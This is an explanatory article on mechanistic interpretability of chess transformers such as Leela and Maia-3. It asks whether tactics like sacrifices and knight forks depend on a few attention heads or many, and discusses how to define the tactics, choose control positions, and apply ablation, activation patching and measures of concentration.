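# Are tactical ideas such as sacrifices computed by a few parts of a game-playing network or spread across it?

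## Chess networks, tactics and the question of where a tactic is computed

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position as input and returns a probability for every possible move, usually with an estimate of who will win. Chess engines normally pair such a network with search, in which the engine plays out thousands of continuations and compares them. The best networks also play well without search, producing a move in a single pass from input to output. Their moves include forks, pins and sacrifices, which chess players call tactics. Without search, any calculation that finds a tactic must happen inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, want to know where in the network this calculation happens.

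One way to find where a network computes a tactic is to remove a part and see which moves the network stops playing. In 1858 Paul Morphy won a game at the Paris opera by sacrificing his queen on b8 with check. A knight had to capture the queen, and Morphy's rook then gave checkmate on d8. Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, also favours the queen move. A short post on the forum LessWrong, *chessformer lens app demo*, reports that removing one of the network's 128 attention heads, the parts that carry information between squares, ends this preference. That head might compute the sacrifice, but it might also support queen moves in general, or checks, or supply something that any good move in that position needs. The post covers one position and gives no figures. Litman's *One attention head carries knight forks* offers the same position, with the player's rating set to 2400, as an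 exercise for readers.

### From a board to a move

The chess networks in this research are mostly transformers, the architecture behind language models. A language model splits text into tokens, and these chess transformers treat each of the 64 squares as a token. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that Maia-3 uses. The input represents each square with twelve numbers, one for each type of piece on either side, with a 1 for the piece that stands there. It also includes the seven previous positions, and the board is always oriented toward the side to move. The network converts each square's numbers into a longer vector (512 numbers in the 23-million-parameter Maia-3). This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

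A layer works in two stages. In the first, each attention head gives every square a set of weights over all 64 squares, and the square takes in information from the others in proportion to those weights. The weight that square *i* gives to square *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}\right)$$

Here *q* and *k* are vectors of length *d* that the head computes from the residual stream at the two squares, and *B* is a bias. After the softmax, the weights are positive and add up to one. In the second stage, a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, processes each square by itself. Litman points out in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* that only attention moves information between squares. A fact such as "this knight attacks that queen" involves two squares, so it has to pass through attention somewhere, which is a good reason to begin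 the search with the heads.

These networks differ from ordinary transformers in the bias *B*. Distance is a less useful guide to which squares are related on a chessboard than to which words are related in a sentence, because a bishop can attack the opposite corner of the board and a knight moves in an L-shape. The Leela network T82 computes the bias with smolgen, a small network that takes the residual stream of the whole board as input and adds its output to the attention scores. Maia-3 uses Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which compresses the board into a short vector and uses that vector to mix learned 64-by-64 templates into a separate bias for each head.

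Monroe and colleagues compared the two terms in the formula on 30,000 positions. For a given head and square, the average correlation across positions was 0.77 for the GAB term and 0.23 for the *q·k* term. Between different squares of the same position, the correlations were 0.005 for GAB and 0.816 for *q·k*. So GAB mostly supplies geometry, such as where a rook on a given square could go, and *q·k* mostly picks out the pieces that matter in the position. The geometry can still change during a game. In one head of a large Leela network with GAB, the bias covers a wide range of piece movements early on and mainly king movement late. A head that resembles a map of knight moves in one position may therefore do something else in another.

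After the last layer the network scores the moves. It derives one vector for each square as a starting point and another for each square as a destination, and the raw score, or logit, of a move from *s* to *t* is the scaled dot product of the two:

$$\mathrm{logit}(s \to t) = \frac{Q_s \cdot K_t}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Pawn promotions need a small addition. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which make up the network's policy. Leela's output stage has a few more steps but also scores a move from its start and end squares alone. For Morphy's sacrifice those are b3, where the queen starts, and b8. The black knight that must capture, the rook and the mating square d8 affect the score only if earlier layers have carried information about them to b3 or b8.

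### The networks and their training

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its training starts with a random network that plays against itself using search. The network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game, the improved network then guides a stronger search, and the cycle repeats. The developers trained T82, a Leela network with 109 million parameters, on search results from an earlier model rather than its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied T82 in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, after adjusting it so that it no longer relied on previous positions. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs. BT4 is a newer and stronger Leela network.

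Maia-3 is trained to predict the move a human would make, including mistakes. Its training data are blitz games that Lichess users played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that every skill level had equal weight. The 79-million-parameter version matches the human move 57.1% of the time, the 23-million version 56.6% and the 5-million version 55.4%. The network also takes both players' ratings as input. It represents each rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a rating of 2000 is 60% the first vector and 40% the second. An experimenter can therefore raise the skill setting without changing the network's weights.

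| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Learned to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela T82 | 15 | 24 | 360 | moves chosen by search |
| Leela BT4 | 15 | 32 | 480 | moves chosen by search |
| Maia-3 5M | 8 | 8 | 64 | moves played by humans |
| Maia-3 23M | 8 | 16 | 128 | moves played by humans |

How a network was trained affects how its results can be interpreted. Leela likely gives a sacrifice a high probability because search favoured such moves in training, whereas Maia-3 likely does so because players of the chosen rating would play it. Maia-3's results therefore reflect how people play as much as the chess itself.

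### Forks, pins and sacrifices

A fork is one move that attacks two pieces at once. The opponent can usually save only one of them with a single reply. Knights are especially good at forking because they jump over other pieces. The most powerful knight fork attacks the king and the queen. The opponent must respond to the check immediately, and the knight takes the queen on the next move. Litman's experiments on Maia-3 use this kind of fork, on the condition that the opponent cannot win the forking piece.

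In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it on the same line. If the piece behind is the king, the rules forbid the pinned piece from leaving the line. A pin is a standing relation between three pieces, and it can make many different moves better or worse. Pins are therefore awkward to study, because no single move's score represents the pin.

A sacrifice gives up material for a later gain. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Right after the first move, the position looks like a blunder because a pawn can capture the knight, and only the later moves show that it is a sacrifice. A fork of king and queen, by contrast, is visible as soon as it is played. Jenner and colleagues note that a network might play knight forks from their geometry alone, without working out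 any consequences. Geometry helps much less with a sacrifice, though a network could still rely on signs that often go with one, such as an exposed king. Before running experiments, researchers need to choose a definition of a sacrifice that sets how much material must be given up and how soon the gain must come.

### Three questions that run together

The claim that a network "has" a tactic in some place can mean three things. The fullest illustration so far is head 5 in layer 5 of Maia-3 5M, or L5H5 (the Maia-3 studies count layers from zero).

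Researchers often use the logit lens to look for a tactic in a network's internal state. It sends the residual stream from a middle layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. *Fork around and find out part 2* (Litman) reports a test on 500 knight forks in which the forking move reached a high score just after the attention stage of layer 5 in 92% of cases, against 18% for the network's second-best move. This is good evidence that something relevant to these forks arrives at layer 5. But the logit lens misses information in a form that the output stage cannot use, so a tactic may be present earlier without being detected. Information can also be readable without having any effect. Monroe and colleagues trained a second model to split Maia-3's feed-forward activity into simpler patterns, and found one that marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. By itself, this does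 not show whether any move depends on that pattern.

To find which components the move depends on, the experimenter has to intervene, either by removing a component (ablation) or by replacing its activity with activity from another position (activation patching). When Litman removed the head L5H5, the network dropped the fork as its first choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the first choice in at most 11.

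A component that affects a tactic may not affect every form of it, and may have other uses. Litman, in *Fork around and find out part 3*, removed the head L5H5 in 250 positions where a pawn, instead of a knight, forks king and queen. The average score of the fork rose by only 0.10. The head did affect many knight moves that fork nothing, and Litman gave up the name "fork detector". Heads in language models can also have several uses. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes one that tracks the width of a line of text and also links the parts of split-up years and the parts of long words.

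Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes, and the tools for testing them differ. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a study of Leela, uses probes (small models that detect a concept in the network's activity) to test whether future moves are predictable, patching to find the squares that matter, and ablation to find the heads that matter. The demonstration with Morphy's queen addresses only dependence on the head, not what else the head does.

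### Localised relative to what

A tactic is localised if the move depends on a few components, and distributed if it depends on many, none of which accounts for most of the effect. Both terms are vague until the researcher specifies what counts as a component, which positions to test, and how to measure the effect.

An attention head is a natural unit to study because it is part of the architecture, but training doesn't require each head to do only one job. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the view that heads and feed-forward layers hold many overlapping computations, so they split BT4 into much finer units. A tactic computed in one head could involve dozens of these units, and one simple pattern could be spread over several heads. Counting heads and counting finer units can therefore give opposite answers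 about whether a tactic is computed in a few parts of the same network or spread across it.

The result depends on the conditions under which the network runs as well as on the positions chosen. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 heads of Maia-3 23M in turn, at nineteen ratings from 700 to 2500. At low ratings an early head, L2H8, is important for forks, and its contribution stays roughly constant, between half and three quarters of a logit, as the rating rises. The effect of two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, on knight forks grows four to eight times, reaching 30% of the total. The weights are the same at every rating, so even for one network and one tactic, no single answer exists to which head carries the fork. It also isn't obvious whether to call the result at 2500 concentrated or spread out,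 because 30% is a large share for two heads out of 128, but most of the effect lies in the others. The total is a sum of absolute changes, so many tiny effects that might otherwise cancel add up and make any one head's share look smaller.

The choice of measure can change the answer just as much. Removing L5H5 from Maia-3 5M lowers the score of a knight fork by 2.94 logits on average, while removing any other head in that layer lowers it by no more than 0.14. By that measure, almost all of the layer's effect comes from one head. Yet with L5H5 removed, the network still preferred the fork in 38 of the 100 positions. Both results are possible because of how the softmax converts scores into probabilities. If all other scores stay the same, a loss of 2.94 logits divides the odds of a move by about 19. A fork that began at 70% falls to about 11% and probably loses first place, whereas one that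 began at 99% falls only to about 84%. A researcher who counts lost moves will therefore find the head less important in positions where the network strongly preferred the fork, even if the head contributes just as much there.

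## Defining a sacrifice so that it can be tested

Whether sacrifices turn out to be localised depends partly on how a researcher defines them. A narrow definition selects positions that resemble one another, so the same few components are likely to matter in all of them, while a loose definition may group positions that have little else in common.

### What counts as giving up material

The simplest rule uses the material balance, which is the value of the player's pieces minus the value of the opponent's. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) counts a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if this balance falls below its starting value somewhere in the principal variation, the line in which both sides play their best moves. On the usual scale, set out in Duolingo's *Engineering Game Review*, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Before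 his queen sacrifice at the opera, Morphy was one point behind, with 24 points against 25. After the knight took the queen he was ten points behind, so the move qualifies.

The rule doesn't always match what chess players mean by a sacrifice. It misses sacrifices that the opponent should decline, because nobody takes the piece in the best line. If the researcher counts material after every move by either side, the rule includes ordinary queen exchanges, because the player who loses their queen first is nine points down until they recapture. It also treats losing a pawn the same as losing a queen.

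A less obvious problem is that the rule applies to a whole line, while experiments usually measure the score of its first move. The copy of Lichess's puzzle database hosted on Hugging Face includes a puzzle in which Black first gives check with the queen on c2, where a rook protects it. The white king moves into the corner, and Black then gives up the queen on c1 so that the rook can give mate. An experimenter who removes heads and measures the score of the first move is testing a safe check, even though the line contains a sacrifice.

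Lichess labels that puzzle a "sacrifice". Its *Puzzle Themes* describes the theme as giving up material for a short time and regaining the advantage through a forced sequence. A program appears to assign the labels by hand-written rules, though the evidence is thin and comes from forums. A contributor to *On Making a Puzzle Creation Algorithm* complains that the code is manually tuned and hard-coded, and a user in *How are these "themes" given to puzzles?* found some theme descriptions too vague and went looking for the code. The labels exist to sort puzzles for players, and the sacrifice category is broad. It also covers a puzzle in which one side gives up a rook for a bishop to free a passed pawn. In another puzzle on Hugging Face, Black's queen takes a pawn on f2, a rook takes the queen, and Black mates three moves later. The database labels this puzzle a sacrifice, a fork, a pin and a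 deflection, so if removing a head spoils the solution, a researcher could report the result under any of the four.

Rudolf Spielmann, an Austrian master of the early twentieth century, distinguished sham sacrifices from real ones. In a sham sacrifice, such as Morphy's famous queen sacrifice, the player can calculate that the material comes back or that mate follows. In a real sacrifice, the player gets something less definite, such as an exposed enemy king, and has to trust that it will be enough. YChess, in *When to sacrifice material*, quotes a Chess.com definition that covers both kinds, in which the player gives up material on purpose for a different or larger goal. Lichess's description requires a forced sequence, so it covers only sham sacrifices.

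A network could find a sham sacrifice by calculating a short line of forced moves, whereas a real sacrifice requires evaluating the resulting position. There is little reason to expect the same heads to compute both, and results from puzzles may not apply to real sacrifices.

### The much narrower royal fork

Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1* (2026) counts a knight move as a royal fork, a simultaneous attack on king and queen, if the knight captures nothing and lands where the opponent cannot immediately take it. Litman left out forks of lesser pieces because they raise further questions, such as whether a bishop is defended and whether it is worth a knight. In the later study of skill levels, Litman required the landing square to be adequately defended and added forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, but left out queen forks because they usually end in an exchange of queens.

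A program can check all of this on the board right after the move, without a principal variation. But a move that fits the rule can also do other things. The running example in Litman's first post is a knight move that forks king and queen and is also checkmate, so a head that matters for this move may matter because of the mate rather than the fork. The post suggests excluding such moves.

A researcher could use a comparably narrow rule for sacrifices, requiring that the queen give check, that the opponent's only legal reply be to capture the queen, and that mate follow on the next move. Morphy's finish would meet this rule, but any result would hold only for this small family of queen sacrifices.

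### How a mixed category can look distributed

Suppose a set of positions contains ten kinds of sacrifice in equal numbers, and each kind depends on a different single head. Removing that head lowers the right move's logit by 3 in positions of that kind. Averaged over the whole set, removing any one of the ten heads lowers it by only 0.3, so the category looks distributed even though each position depends on one head.

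A researcher can guard against this by measuring concentration within each position before averaging. If $e_h(x)$ is the change in the move's logit when head *h* is removed in position *x*, then over *N* positions

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\max_h |e_h(x)|}{\sum_h |e_h(x)|}$$

In the example *C* is 1, while the same ratio from the averaged effects is 0.1. A high *C* doesn't show that the network has one head for sacrifices, because a different head may lead in every position. The researcher also has to check which heads lead, and whether positions with the same leading head have anything in common. Litman was wary of a similar problem with knight forks, where an average over many moves can hide that the moves fall into two groups, and used bar charts of the individual positions instead of average curves.

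Averages can also make a category look more localised than it is. Sandmann and colleagues assembled a set of 8,648 puzzles, of which 87.3% involve a sacrifice, but 76.9% of the correct moves are checks and 77.9% are captures. A head that supports checks in general would have a large average effect on these puzzles and could easily be mistaken for a sacrifice head.

### Which positions enter the experiment

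Most studies use positions where the network already plays the tactic, since otherwise there may be no computation to find. Jenner and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in a puzzle it gets wrong. But using only solved puzzles removes sacrifices more often than other tactics. Sandmann and colleagues looked at "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela T82 solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. In a general sample, 57% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. The odds of being forgotten rather than solved were thus nearly four times as high for puzzles with a sacrifice as for those without. An experiment that uses only solved puzzles therefore covers only the sacrifices that later layers left in place.

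Litman's forks have a similar bias. Litman reported a subset of positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating from 700 to 2500, so that the measured move was always the one the network would play. Of 500 positions for each piece, 368 knight forks, 261 pawn forks, 243 bishop forks and 238 rook forks met this condition. The subset therefore contains only forks that the network plays even when it imitates weak players. The first post also took its positions from games in which someone had played the fork, and Litman concedes that this may leave out forks that are harder to see.

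Puzzles with one winning line have an unambiguous right answer and, if the opponent's replies are forced, a known sequence of future moves. They leave out positions where the network has to choose between several good moves. They probably also leave out most real sacrifices, because uncertain compensation rarely makes one move clearly better than all others.

Jenner and colleagues also wanted positions that simple pattern recognition could not solve. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and ran them through a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

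- the weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the principal variation;
- Leela T82 gave at least 50% to each of those moves;
- the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that this reply was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, passed. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to fit the results.

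The filter changed the mix of tactics. The first move and the reply ended on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. Jenner and colleagues attribute this to sacrifices, which the weak network may find especially hard. A shared square is only a rough sign of a sacrifice, because an even trade also has one. Most of the effects they measured were stronger where the squares coincided, so averages over the filtered set probably overstate how much the same mechanisms matter in ordinary puzzles. The filter can also hide simple mechanisms, because if both networks find an easy sacrifice in the same way, the puzzle is removed and the effect of the responsible heads in Leela is not measured.

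### Morphy's queen move with and without the sacrifice

A matched pair is two positions that differ in the tactic and in as little else as possible. Morphy's finish allows an unusually close match. The pair below is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment.

In the game position, `4kb1r/p2n1ppp/4q3/4p1B1/4P3/1Q6/PPP2PPP/2KR4` with White to move, the queen goes to b8 and the knight on d7 has to take it. The knight's move opens the d-file for the rook, which mates on d8 with the support of the bishop on g5.

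If a black bishop replaces the black knight on d7, the queen can still give check on b8, but no black piece can take it. Black's only legal reply is to block with the bishop on c8, which again opens the d-file and lets the rook mate on d8. The first move, its strength and the mating pattern are the same, and so is the starting material count, because a bishop and a knight are both worth 3. But White's material balance falls by nine points in the first position and doesn't change in the second.

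If removing a head lowers the score of the queen move equally in both positions, the head probably serves something they share, such as queen checks or the coming mate. A drop in the first position alone would fit a head for sacrifices. It would also fit a head that registers whether an enemy piece attacks the destination square, which matters for many moves that sacrifice nothing. Moving White's bishop from g5 to e3 helps to separate these explanations, because without its support the black king can simply take the rook on d8. This gives four positions, all with the same queen check:

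| Black piece on d7 | White bishop on g5 | White bishop on e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Sacrifice: Black must take the queen, and the rook mates | Blunder: Black takes the queen, and there is no mate |
| Bishop | Safe mate: Black must block, and the rook mates | Plain check: White loses no queen, but the rook does not mate |

If *e* is the drop in the queen move's logit when the head is removed, the part that belongs to the combination is

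$$I = e_{\text{sacrifice}} - e_{\text{blunder}} - e_{\text{safe mate}} + e_{\text{plain check}}$$

If the head simply adds one contribution for an attacked destination square and another for the mate, *I* is zero. A value far from zero would mean the head matters especially when the two occur together. Litman applied the same calculation to the logits of knight forks, with the check and the attack on the queen as the two features.

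The match is imperfect because a bishop on d7 covers different squares from a knight, and moving White's bishop also gives the black king an escape on e7. In the sacrifice, Black's reply lands on b8, where the queen stands, but in the safe mate it lands on c8. The swap therefore also changes the overlap of squares that was associated with stronger effects in Jenner and colleagues' data. The original Leela T82 takes earlier positions as input, and an edited board has no real history, so a test on Leela should use the version that Jenner and colleagues adjusted to work from the current board alone. The design would also need many games in which a similar swap is possible, because one set of four positions is too few.

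### Other controls

Editing the board is one kind of control. For knight forks, Litman deleted the enemy queen to leave only the check, or moved the enemy king to leave only the attack on the queen. The new position had to be legal, and a moved king could not defend the knight's landing square or be put in check by the knight move, even by a discovered check. Such edits usually make the move weaker, since a knight check that wins no queen is seldom the best move. The Morphy pair avoids this because both versions mate equally quickly.

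Jenner and colleagues automated their edits. Their program adds or removes a pawn, or moves another piece to an empty square, and keeps changes that push Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network. This produces controls for thousands of positions. But the program does not control why the move stops being good, so one edit may remove the mate while another adds a defender.

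Other controls leave the board alone or use different positions:

- **The same piece without the tactic.** *Fork around and find out part 3* uses knight moves that attack a defended or worthless target, and quiet knight moves that create no new attack. For Morphy's move, the counterpart would be queen checks that lose nothing.
- **The same tactic with another piece.** Litman's pawn forks of king and queen are of this kind. For sacrifices, a researcher could use rooks or knights given up for the same kind of mate.
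- **The same position with another good move.** Litman compares the fork with the network's most probable other move, which holds the whole board fixed. The comparison move is chosen once, at a rating of 1500, and kept for all other ratings, so that a change in the result cannot come from a change of move.

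## Finding the parts a move depends on and measuring their spread

After choosing positions and controls, an experimenter can change each component in turn and record the effect on the move's score. Several experimental choices can alter these results, sometimes enough to make a move that depends on a few components look distributed, or the reverse.

### Choosing what to measure

The experimenter first needs a number for how strongly the network favours the move. Litman uses the move's raw logit in the Maia-3 sweeps. Jenner and colleagues use the log-odds, the logarithm of the move's probability divided by the probability of everything else. In terms of the logits *z*, the log-odds of a move *m* are

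$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = z_m - \log\sum_{n \neq m} e^{z_n}$$

The log-odds compare a move with all its rivals at once, and the logit difference compares it with one chosen rival.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same intervention. Suppose a position has three playable moves: a queen sacrifice with a logit of 6, another queen move with a logit of 4 and a rook move with a logit of 1. Removing a certain head lowers the logits of both queen moves by 2 and leaves the rook move's logit unchanged.

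| Measure for the sacrifice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Logit difference from the rook move | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Logit difference from the other queen move | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 1.95 | 1.69 | −0.26 |
| Probability | 87.6% | 84.4% | −3.2 points |
| Top move | sacrifice | sacrifice | none |

This head supports queen moves in general, but only the comparison with the other queen move makes that clear. The head looks important judging by the raw logit and irrelevant by the top move.

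Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict. A raw logit has no fixed baseline, since adding the same amount to every move's logit leaves the policy unchanged. The logit difference avoids that problem, but it can rise only because the comparison move's logit fell, so it helps to check both logits separately.

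Probability understates effects on moves that are already near 0% or 100%, and it can hide components that lower a move's score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined a sentence-completion task in the language model GPT-2 small, where earlier work had found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. Measuring the logit difference revealed both heads, but measuring probability missed one, because the correct name started at about 3% and could hardly fall further. Likewise, when a game-playing network gives a sacrifice almost no probability, measuring probability could miss a head that lowers the sacrifice's score.

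Counting how often the top move changes has the opposite fault. If ten components each contribute a little, the one whose removal happens to push the move out of first place gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding candidates. They prefer a count of right and wrong answers for the final check because it records what the network actually does.

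One argument for using logits holds only loosely in chess. In a language model, a word's score is nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of different components roughly add up. A chess move's score is a product of two vectors, so if one head improves the start-square vector and another improves the destination vector, part of the gain exists only when both heads are present. Removing either head loses that shared part, so the two separate losses add up to more than the loss from removing both heads together.

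### Removing one component at a time

The next step is a sweep, in which the experimenter runs the network on a position, records the measure, and then repeats the run once for each component, replacing that component's output and recomputing everything after it. The drop in the measure is the component's effect. Litman's sweep of Maia-3 23M covered only the attention heads, so it could not show how much a move depends on the eight feed-forward layers.

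A large effect means that, in this position, the move needs something in the component's normal output. What that "something" is depends on what the experimenter puts in its place:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zeros, which amounts to subtracting it from the residual stream. Litman uses this method.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over many positions. On a chessboard, it makes sense to average each square separately.
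- **Resample ablation** uses the output from another position.

Suppose a head adds 2 logits to a certain move in every position, and a further 0.3 in positions with a fork. In a position with a fork, zero ablation gives an effect of 2.3 and mean ablation an effect of about 0.3. Both results are correct, but only the smaller one isolates the head's response to the fork. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the network. But an average of many outputs may not resemble any output the head produces. Resampling avoids this by using the head's output from another position, though the result is noisier because it depends on which position is used. To reduce this noise, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts in its study of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

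Zero ablation can even give an effect with the wrong sign. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size, and removing an output usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the change in a logit when a head in the last layer is replaced:

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

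Here *S* and *S′* are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and Δ*D* is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit. If the logit is 10, the head adds 0.1, and *S/S′* is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is about −0.1. Removing the head therefore raises the answer's score by about 0.1, even though the head supports that answer. Small effects in a sweep may therefore be artefacts of the rescaling. Leela T82 rescales the residual stream itself after every stage, so the effect of an early ablation passes through many rescalings before the output.

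### Patching between two positions

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including information unrelated to the tactic, whereas activation patching changes only what differs between two chosen positions. For Morphy's sacrifice, the original position can serve as the "clean" one. In the "corrupted" one, White's bishop is on e3 instead of g5, so the queen check on b8 just loses the queen.

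*PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes three runs of the network. The experimenter runs the network on the first position and saves its activations, then runs it on the second position and records the output. The experimenter then repeats the second run, replacing one activation with its saved value from the first run. That activation may be the output of a head, or the residual stream on one square after one layer.

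Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity. If the queen move loses support, the network needed the original activation. Copying in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the move back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple logical example to show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a later layer supports a move by combining the outputs of heads A and B, and the corrupted position spoils both.

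| The later layer needs | Corrupted A in the clean run | Clean A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | the move loses support | nothing changes |
| either A or B | nothing changes | the move regains support |

*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but in the first row of the table, clean A has no effect even though the move depends on it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will miss one of the two arrangements.

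A sufficient component also need not be where the network works out the tactic, because a late component receives the results of earlier ones. In the extreme case, copying the final vectors on b3 and b8 from the clean run restores the logit of Morphy's queen move exactly, because the output stage scores the move from those two vectors alone. This doesn't show where the network connected the rook, the bishop and the mating square.

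The results also depend on which detail the corruption changes. In the sentence-completion task, changing the second mention of one name revealed only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the other two names in the sentence, almost every method found all three. Similarly, moving Morphy's bishop would reveal components that respond to the support for the mating rook but miss those that respond only to the knight's capture on b8, because that capture is possible in both positions. Finding those components requires changing the piece on d7.

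### When a move becomes readable

Ablation and patching show which components matter, and the logit lens shows roughly at which layer the move appears. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reading the residual stream after a given layer is equivalent to zero-ablating every later attention and feed-forward stage. To apply the lens to Leela, they removed those later outputs but kept the rescaling steps, which in this network act on the stream itself. In a tournament between the resulting players, the one read after the first layer reached a rating of 609, the one read after layer 11 reached 1117, and the complete network reached 2268. The moves read from the middle layers therefore make some sense as chess, but are mostly those of a weak player.

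Measuring when a move appears in the network requires a threshold. Litman read Maia-3 at 18 points, from the input to the end of the last layer, and recorded when a fork's logit passed 75% of its final value. Recording when the fork becomes the top move would not distinguish a rise in its own logit from a fall in its rivals' logits.

A move that crosses either threshold can still drop back below it in a later layer, as happens in Leela's forgotten puzzles. The ranking of moves in Leela's middle layers has almost no correlation with the final ranking. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a general tendency of this kind in five of seven families of language models. The vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, so each layer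 partly cancelled what the previous one had added. The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, lacked the pattern, and the study did not include chess networks. The finding is still a good reason to record both the first layer at which a move crosses the threshold and the layer after which it stays above it.

A probe can find information that the logit lens misses because the experimenter trains it to read a particular concept. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the destination of the player's move after the current one. It was right 92% of the time when it read Leela's activations and 15% of the time when it read those of a copy with random weights. The difference shows that the probe did not compute the destination entirely by itself, and that Leela's training put the information in its activations.

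But a probe's high accuracy shows only that the information is present. Sandmann and colleagues found that probes could still read the future moves of the winning line in the forgotten puzzles, where Leela plays something else. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that this type of probe cannot read.

### Three numbers for the list of effects

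Once the sweep is complete, the experimenter has an effect $e_i$ for every component *i*. The simplest measure of concentration is the largest component's share of the total:

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\max_i |e_i|}{\sum_i |e_i|}$$

Averaged over positions, this is the quantity *C* used earlier to guard against mixed categories. It ignores how the rest of the effect is divided. If the top head has 40%, the other 60% could come from one more head or from a hundred. The effective number of components takes the whole list into account:

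$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |e_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

It equals 1 if a single component has all the effect, and *n* if *n* components have equal effects and the others none.

The third number is Litman's causal centre of mass, the average layer of the components, weighted by the size of their effects. If component *i* is in layer $\ell_i$,

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,|e_i|}{\sum_i |e_i|}$$

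An invented network with five layers, numbered 0 to 4, and two heads per layer shows how the three differ. In each case below, the absolute effects add up to 4 logits.

| Effects of the ten heads | Largest share | Effective number | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 2 has 3.1, the other nine have 0.1 each | 77.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| One head in layer 0 and one in layer 4 have 1.6 each, the other eight have 0.1 each | 40% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
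| All ten heads have 0.4 each | 10% | 10 | 2.0 |

The centre of mass is the same for all three cases, even though neither of the important heads in the second case is near layer 2. Adding the standard deviation of the layers doesn't solve the problem, because it is about 1.4 for the ten equal heads and 1.9 for the two heads at the ends, so the more concentrated case has the larger value. Both numbers describe depth and don't measure how many components contribute.

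In Litman's data, the centre of mass for knight forks moves 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rises from 700 to 2500, compared with 0.52 for pawn forks. Two heads, L5H2 and L7H12, play a large part in the change for knights, but this can't be inferred from the 0.88 figure, because small gains in dozens of late heads could produce the same shift.

Share and effective number also have a weakness, because they count noise as effect. Suppose one head in a network of 128 has a true effect of 3 logits, and the other 127 have none but show random changes of 0.03 logits each, which add up to 3.8. The largest share falls from 100% to 44% and the effective number rises from 1 to 5.1, although the computation is the same. An experimenter can estimate the noise by repeating the sweep with different replacement positions, and leave out effects whose sign changes. Comparisons between networks should also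 account for the number of heads, since an effective number of 10 means more concentration among Leela T82's 360 heads than among Maia-3 5M's 64.

### Why single removals err in both directions

All three numbers assume that each $e_i$ measures how much the move depends on that component. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the same fact, and a later layer needs it from only one of them. Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the move's logit by 3. If removing a third head, C, lowers it by 0.5, the sweep gives effects of 0, 0 and 0.5. The largest share is 100% and the effective number is 1, so the move appears to depend on C alone.

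When part of a network is damaged, later parts can also compensate. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from their language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score (its logit), lowered it less. These reactions were strongest when a middle layer was removed, and they then restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the repair.

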